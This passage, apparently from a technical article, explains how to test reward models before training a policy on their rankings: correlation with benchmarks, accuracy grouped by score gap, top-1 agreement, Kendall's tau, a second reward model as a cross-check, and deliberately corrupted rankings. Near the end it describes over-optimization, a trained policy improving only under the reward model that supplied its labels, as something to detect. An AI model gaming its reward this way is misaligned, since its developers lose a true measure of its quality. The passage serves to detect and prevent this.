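The paper calls these correlations strong, and they are higher than those of two earlier benchmarks, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. But two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper also gives narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from comparing only six models.

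The judge needs to differ from the reward model in more than size. If both prefer long answers, the judge's ratings will keep rising as answers get longer, and the test won't detect the problem. Human ratings of a few hundred responses from late in training are a useful check on the judge.

### What to measure before training on rankings

Standard benchmarks help rule out weak reward models. A developer choosing a reward model to rank responses also needs to test each candidate on the kind of lists it will rank. A few hundred prompts, with responses from the current policy and trusted human rankings of those responses, are enough for a rough estimate of its quality.

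It is useful to group pairs by the gap between their reward-model scores and measure accuracy in each group. If accuracy climbs from 60% for the narrowest gaps to 95% for the widest, dropping close pairs will remove many mistakes. If it levels off at 80%, some mistakes have wide gaps, and dropping close pairs won't remove them. With 200 pairs in a group and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about three percentage points.

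Top-1 agreement matters most for losses that depend heavily on which response is ranked first, such as losses trained on labels that name only the best response, and Mallows-RMJ early in training. For the Plackett–Luce loss, the developer should also check how often the reward model ranks a good response last, because that mistake removes more of the training signal than wrongly ranking a response first.

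Kendall's tau on the same lists measures how well the reward model orders all the responses. The lists should be as long as those planned for training, since longer lists contain pairs that are closer in quality. In online training, or after the policy has changed a lot, the developer should draw new lists and measure again. If tau falls from 0.6 to 0.3 during training, pairwise accuracy has dropped from 80% to 65%, assuming no ties.

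A second reward model, preferably with a different starting model and different training data, can rank the lists again. If the two rankings differ mainly in neighbouring places, a top-k label or a wider minimum gap may be enough. If they often have different top responses, people should check some of those lists before training begins. The second model can also score the trained policy's outputs. An improvement that appears only under the reward model that supplied the labels may be over-optimization.

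In the remaining test, the developer adds errors to trusted rankings, then trains one small policy on the clean rankings and another on the corrupted ones, as Wu and colleagues did. The errors should resemble those found in the earlier checks. If the reward model picks the wrong winner in 20% of lists, the developer can put a wrong response first in 20% of the trusted rankings. To test for length bias, the developer can move longer responses up rather than random ones. Training one policy with a pairwise objective and another with a listwise objective on the same corrupted lists then shows which objective's performance drops more with this reward model's errors.
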